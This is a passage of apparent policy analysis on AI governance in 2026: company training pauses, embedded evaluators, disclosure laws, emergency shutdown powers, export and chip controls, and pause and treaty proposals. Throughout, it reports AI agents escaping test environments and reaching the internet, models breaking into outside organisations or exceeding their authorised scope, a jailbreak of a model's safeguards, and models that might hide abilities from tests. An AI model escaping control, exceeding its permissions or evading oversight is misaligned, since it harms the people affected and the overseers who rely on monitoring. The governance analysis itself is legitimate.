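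The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1. The company did not disclose the restart until October 23, three weeks later.

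The agents had escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out escape routes that are harder to exploit. The test was serious, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided that it had passed.

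The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Holding back a release protects customers, but it does less to guard against a model escaping during training or testing, which is how both the July and September incidents began.

Anthropic announced its pause on August 31, after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations. It did not let outsiders check the pause in any way comparable to the METR and Redwood review at OpenAI.

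The pauses led to repairs but gained hardly any time. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all AI research worldwide had stopped for those 25 days, a law that takes three years to put in place would have had a 36 percent chance of being ready in time instead of 35 percent, assuming a median deadline two years away.

### Examiners inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI then did quite different things.

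Anthropic's arrangement is the stronger one. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work there. The team's six members have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

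Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task.

- Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
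- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring again.
- Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, during six weeks on site (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

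Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

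Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He concludes that the scheme plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the White House Accord but not Altman's earlier promise.

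Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors or set the terms of their access, and their agency can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish. Publishing is still useful, because METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating changed outside forecasts by years, despite the redactions.

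### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP lists Sam Altman among the signatories, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

The accord covers today's frontier models, so its title is confusing. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

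Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the process and receives the reports.

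The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor has to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with a weak control that works as its designers intended. The accord has no penalties and no promise to slow down or stop.

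By early December, the clearest evidence of compliance was for the third layer at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both brought in evaluators and linked them to the accord. OpenAI's assessors had not been working long enough to show much. There is little comparable public evidence for Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, and little evidence that the new board committees have made any company change a decision.

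### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Imagine two companies, A and B, that would both prefer a slower race. Each scores the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B slows down | B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A keeps racing** | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

The best outcome for both companies is to slow down together. But if A slows down alone, it loses its customers and influence, and the danger remains. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it slows down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it races, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that want to slow down can therefore both keep racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

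Outside evaluators could help by showing each of two companies what the other is doing. With six companies, each needs more trust in its rivals. If one racing company is enough to spoil the result, and each of a company's five rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

The problem is harder if a company values winning alone more than a shared slowdown. If A scores 5 instead of 3 for racing alone, it does better by racing whatever B does, and better information doesn't help. Slowing is always better for A only if racing carries a penalty of more than 2 points, and neither company can impose that penalty on the other by promising to slow down.

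The 2026 pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its training for a week or two without waiting for its rivals. This partly answers the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge months earlier and still paused some of its work, so its pause did not depend on a written promise.

However, OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in November California sued it, citing 80 incidents (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Continuing without repairs could have led to more lawsuits and driven customers away. Both training pauses ended when OpenAI considered its own systems secure enough, and neither depended on another company slowing down. They are therefore weak evidence about a six-month pause, during which a rival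 could catch up and there might be no particular fault to repair.

The companies could try to agree on a slower pace, as Amodei proposed. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so they might first need the government's permission.

### Safety washing

Critics call it "safety washing" when a company makes a show of safety to improve its reputation or avoid regulation without doing much to reduce the danger. They have grounds to suspect AI companies of this, because Anthropic dropped its promise to stop as competition intensified, and OpenAI gave its assessors less than Altman had promised. Both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, although Anthropic later became more open. Trump, who opposes most binding rules, has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

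OpenAI delayed its research and accepted a lasting increase in computing costs. Anthropic let METR publish a report that made Anthropic's work look more dangerous. These steps went further than measures taken purely for show would have, and they changed what the companies did, even if not enough.

Voluntary steps can also become law. Developers began publishing safety policies by choice in 2023, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such policies and follow them. The existing policies showed legislators that the rule was workable, and companies could hardly call it impossible. The accord allows for this too, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But California mostly adopted the part that companies found easiest. It requires them to describe their safeguards and does not set a common level of danger at which they must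 stop.

Older industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical industry association created a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care, which its American counterpart adopted in 1988. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that the American members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's good reputation.

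The American nuclear industry did better after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares its ratings with the heads of all the companies. In a 1994 history, Joseph Rees credits the institute with large improvements in safety. Its ratings can affect insurance costs, and it is backed by a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. METR's access at Anthropic resembles the nuclear inspections, but no regulator has to act on what METR finds.

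## What disclosure laws, audits and emergency powers can do

A company can't rewrite a law when a rival catches up, as it can with its own promises. But a law reduces danger only if it changes someone's behavior in a way that prevents harm.

AI could cause harm in three main ways. People could misuse a model, as when a hacker uses one to look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Current agents can also do damage that nobody asked for, as happened at Hugging Face, but people can still stop them and repair the damage. With a much stronger system, people might lose control permanently, so a law that applies only after an incident would come too late.

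### What California dropped after the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

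The bill relied on developers' fear of lawsuits to make them test more and hold back dangerous models. But nobody knew how to measure the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would probably have reviewed that judgement only after something went wrong.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill judged models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security. This is a good objection when the risk is misuse, because small models keep acquiring abilities that only large ones used to have. It is weaker when the risk is loss of control, because the systems most likely to escape human control are the most capable ones, which usually cost the most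 to train.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the safety plan and the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing risky models and the compulsory audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plan and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

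The law lets a developer weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

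The reporting rule may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House in 2026, would make any loss of control of a frontier model a critical safety incident.

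Even a full report helps only if somebody acts on it, and hardly anyone did when Anthropic disclosed Mythos's escape.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. New York's law gives developers less time to report incidents than California's does, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could matter more than the law's fines, because its staff's job will be to read what developers submit.

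Illinois also has a law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists it with the California and New York laws as a closely related safety statute that the federal bill is meant to pre-empt.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and adopt a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

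| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Can officials withdraw a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Yes, from the EU market | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

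The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual sales up to $600 million. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. That threat works only on companies that want European customers, and it wouldn't stop an American developer from training the same model in the United States.

New York has not penalised anyone under its law because the duties begin in January 2027. By early December, California's law had applied for 11 months and the Commission had had the power to fine for four. Those periods are too short to show whether penalties change what developers do. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may give a better idea of what a state can enforce when a company's agents misbehave.

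### Who chooses the auditor

A company has less reason to exaggerate its safety if an outsider will check. But an auditor that depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient.

Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this problem in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

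The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and report at least twice a year. It would also examine models the company uses only internally, which matters because a dangerous model could do harm before release.

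However, the developer would choose its own verifier. A verifier could lose its licence for passing an unsafe model, but nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

Verifiers would also apply a weak standard. Under it, safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would pass easily, because the expected loss is only $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. Many people would refuse that gamble, and the company would receive much of the benefit while others bore most of the risk.

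A verifier can recommend corrections, and the company must answer within 14 days. The bill would fine a company for withholding access or failing to answer, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting the advice. Officials could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. They could also raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in about 27 months a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computation, and the bill would not cover the new model.

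### Two proposed powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of several specified things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack by itself or escaping its developer's control.

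The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it would take effect as soon as the company received it. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

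The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. The House text would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would apply to systems that were trained with more than $100 million of computing power and bring the company at least $500 million a year. The department could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

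Unlike the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, this power can be used only after an incident. The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite OpenAI's escaped models as a reason for the bill, but those models escaped during a structured test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the test ended when the models escaped, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". One of the models may not be covered anyway, because it was unreleased and the bill appears to cover only technology that a company offers to others.

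The sponsors had a bill ready when the attack drew attention, but it probably fits poorly because they had written it for a different incident. The published draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers. The bill is still evidence that the Overton window has moved. California's governor vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, and two years later one had sponsors from both parties in Congress.

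Neither power would help much once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are on computers the developer doesn't control. An order can stop a company from running its model, but it can't recall a copy that somebody has downloaded or that the model has made of itself.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to find flaws in software despite Fable's safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials. According to Bove, Dario Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

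At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The order affected hundreds of millions of people within hours, after a voluntary request had failed.

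The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters to control sales of chip-making equipment to China, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never applied export controls to AI models and access to them in this way.

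Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows it. A user abroad receives answers but never the model itself, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export-control rules. Commerce might reply that rivals can train a copy on a large number of answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners everywhere. The government would have had a better argument if it hadn't rescinded, in 2025, a Biden-era rule that was to put model weights on the export-control list.

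Supporters of the order defend it as a precaution. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that officials who suspect a dangerous leak should stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. The main disagreement is over how much evidence should justify a shutdown. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants it used through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company objected that the letter gave no details and that the flaws were minor and could be found by other models too.

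Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, all eight of the other models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's own tests, but if they are right, the order removed little danger, because a hacker could have switched models. The tests also support Newsom's point about size.

On June 26 Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them and a week after the company Legion Legaltech had challenged the order in court. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and to report malicious use. Sobhan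 (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

The suspension also affected other companies and countries. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Trump refused Britain an exemption, and some European lawmakers concluded that the EU needed its own AI. Foreign security staff lost a tool they had been using for defence.

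The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic obeyed it. The company had good reason to obey even a legally weak order, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and open conflict with the government could have spoiled the sale. A company with less to lose might have gone to court. The order covered only two models and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one.

The FRONTIER Act would give such decisions a clearer process, but it could also limit federal officials' power. Its emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export-control letter sent for that reason would be unenforceable. Officials could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, as the June letter did with military intelligence.

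### Controls on chips

Chip export controls try to keep Chinese developers from getting the computing power that frontier models need. If they work, American companies can be more careful without losing their lead, and fewer developers can build dangerous systems. The controls can fail if officials approve sales, if smugglers supply the chips, or if Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. All three problems came up in 2026.

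Commerce approved the sales itself. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had cleared chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s and ran at 40 percent of that speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. None of the cleared chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

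Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped smuggle restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the day Huang returned, about a year after the case went to the Justice Department.

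A Chinese developer could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in a foreign data center and using them over the internet. The Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against this until November 16, 2026.

This record suggests that controls on hardware can weaken even when both parties in Congress support them. Commercial pressure continues between bursts of public attention, and the November measures followed a scandal. A law would be harder to relax than a licensing policy, and the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. But enforcement would still depend on the government's willingness to investigate a powerful company's customers.

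### Which threats the measures address

| Measure | Misuse | Accidents with current agents | Loss of control of much stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Exposes weak safeguards, but stops nobody | Lets other companies learn from incidents | May give early warning |
| Audits | Can test safeguards before release | Can find gaps in isolation and monitoring | Helps unless the model behaves differently when tested |
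| Emergency orders | Can cut off users quickly, but not downloaded copies | Can limit the damage after a first incident | Works only before the model spreads beyond the company's computers |
| Chip controls | Do little about models that already exist | Do almost nothing | May slow Chinese developers, but not American ones |

Audits look most useful against accidents. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks with one researcher each, so a permanent team with a legal right of access would probably find more. Liability could give companies another reason to fix such flaws. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, one from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Misuse is harder to prevent because a hacker can choose among many models, including foreign ones that American law doesn't reach.

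Loss of control over a much stronger system would probably begin inside a company, perhaps while AI was doing most of the research. SB 53's summaries touch on internal use, and Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. But of the American laws and bills discussed here, only the FRONTIER Act combines inspection of internal use with a power to stop it. Its verifiers would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

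Combining emergency powers with verifiers inside the company could make a large difference. Suppose officials who rely on public information have a 20 percent chance of noticing a dangerous model in time, a 50 percent chance of acting once they notice, and a 70 percent chance that their order arrives before the model spreads. Their chance of success is then 7 percent. If the verifiers raise the chance of noticing to 60 percent, the chance of success rises to 21 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and a model that recognised the tests and hid its abilities would lower the chance of success.

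## Whether a pause, a ban or a treaty would work

An emergency order can stop a model after somebody notices that it is dangerous, but the strongest proposals would stop companies from building such models at all. To do that, a government has to define what it forbids, find out whether anyone is building it anyway, and persuade other countries to stop too.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

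Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Their one-page summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed" instead of "exceeds", so that version would have banned AGI as well.

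The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this part could matter sooner. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring also list the capacity to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation, both of which existing models have already done. Accounts differ on whether the bill bans every system with such traits or treats some of the traits as warning signs, so it is unclear how many of today's models it would prohibit.

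The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unless the bill has an exception, a company couldn't fix a weak safeguard by fine-tuning a model it already sells.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years.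 Companies could lose their permission to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and assets linked to a violation (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

Nobody can say how long an AI department would take to become "fully staffed". The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more. The president would nominate its secretary, so a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly, issue minimal rules and end the pause. The Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone.

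The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill. About two-thirds of likely voters backed it in one poll. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, built on it in his own proposal, which would also ban recursive self-improvement. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Sanders demanded both the pause and the ban again on the Senate floor on December 2, when the bill was still in committee.

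### How a fixed threshold weakens

Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, a limit of 10^25 operations would cover less and less as developers found better methods. If methods improve *g*-fold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will fit under a limit of 10^25 after *t* years, where

*t* = log 10 / log *g*

With a threefold improvement each year, which is close to the estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, that takes about 2.1 years. If AI made research on methods about 1.6 times as fast, the yearly improvement would be sixfold, and it would take about 1.3 years.

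Whether the pause covers a model can depend on how much text the model is trained on, because the threshold is 10^25 training operations. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced an open model called Ergo on December 1 that uses 55 billion parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, a short piece of text, so Ergo would reach the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens. If Amazon trained it on 25 trillion, the pause wouldn't apply to it.

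The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and, unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act, could lower it. If methods improve threefold each year, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two to keep covering the same capabilities. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10^20, an amount of computation that a single H200 chip could do in about five days. The threshold needed by then would probably be higher, because some methods only help in large models. But a limit on computation can't keep working for decades if methods keep improving at this rate.

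A pause would slow improvements in training efficiency, because developers need large training runs to test their ideas. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. If a pause cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold, instead of 2.1. Researchers could still run experiments below the limit, though, and existing AI systems could help them.

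### What happens when a pause ends

During a pause, companies may keep buying chips for their existing products, and they could use all of them to train a new model when the pause ends. This unused training capacity is called an overhang. If available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year pause could end with a jump of about six times (2.5 × 2.5). If methods also kept improving threefold a year, the jump would be equivalent to using about 56 times as much computation. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3.

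Opponents conclude that a pause replaces several small advances with one large, more dangerous one. Supporters can reply that companies would have reached the same point by then anyway, without the two years of preparation. A sudden jump is still worse in one respect, because people lose the chance to learn about each model's faults by using it before the next one arrives.

Governments could spread the jump out by raising the limit gradually. If they raised it 1.5-fold at a time, a sixfold increase would take five steps, with time for tests after each. The overhang might also be smaller than these figures, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, the jump after two years would be 2.25-fold. But a company that expected the pause to end soon might keep buying chips.

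Some company leaders now favour limiting the speed of AI development instead of stopping it. On November 30, Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", Phillips reports.

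A fixed wait between generations of models slows fast development more than slow development. If a generation takes 26 weeks, a two-week wait reduces the pace by 7 percent. If recursive self-improvement shortened a generation to four weeks, the same wait would reduce the pace by a third. But a company could avoid much of the delay by calling each new model an update to the old one, so a law would have to define when a model counts as new.

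### What inspectors would have to check

Larger forbidden training runs are harder to hide. The figures below assume a 90-day run on H200 chips that operate at 40 percent of their maximum speed and use about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

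Forbidden runs also become easier to hide as methods improve and the threshold has to fall. A site that uses 45 megawatts needs a large power connection and cooling equipment visible to satellites. One that uses 4.5 megawatts could pass for an ordinary factory, and 320 chips fit in a room.

Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of the chips. They could count new ones at the factories, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the special memory they use. However, China is building its own supply, and nobody has a complete record of chips that were sold earlier or smuggled. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, the other 100,000 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in three days.

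Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. In one method, proposed by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check that the results matched. This works for ordinary training, but reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it also does for customers.

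Experts think only some of these checks are ready. Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods in 2024. Governments already use several of them, such as satellite images, customs records and informants. Inspections of data centers and chip factories would need each country's consent but little new technology. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. But developers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology.

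The draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in 2025 is designed to make cheating difficult even if monitoring is imperfect. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors monitor. With 16 H100s, which are about as fast as the newer H200s, a run of 10^24 operations would take about five years.

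The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or monitoring harder. This ban addresses threshold erosion directly, but it is the hardest part of the draft to enforce because researchers can share a new training method by email. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scientists would lose some freedom to publish, and officials would have to decide which mathematical research was dangerous. MIRI's researchers think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they expect advances in AI to weaken it and admit that the political will is missing.

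*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats instead of inspectors. It argues that countries can deter one another, without signing an agreement, by being ready to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through superintelligence. They would use cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centers. But a country would need to recognise such a project in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

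### When a country would choose to stop

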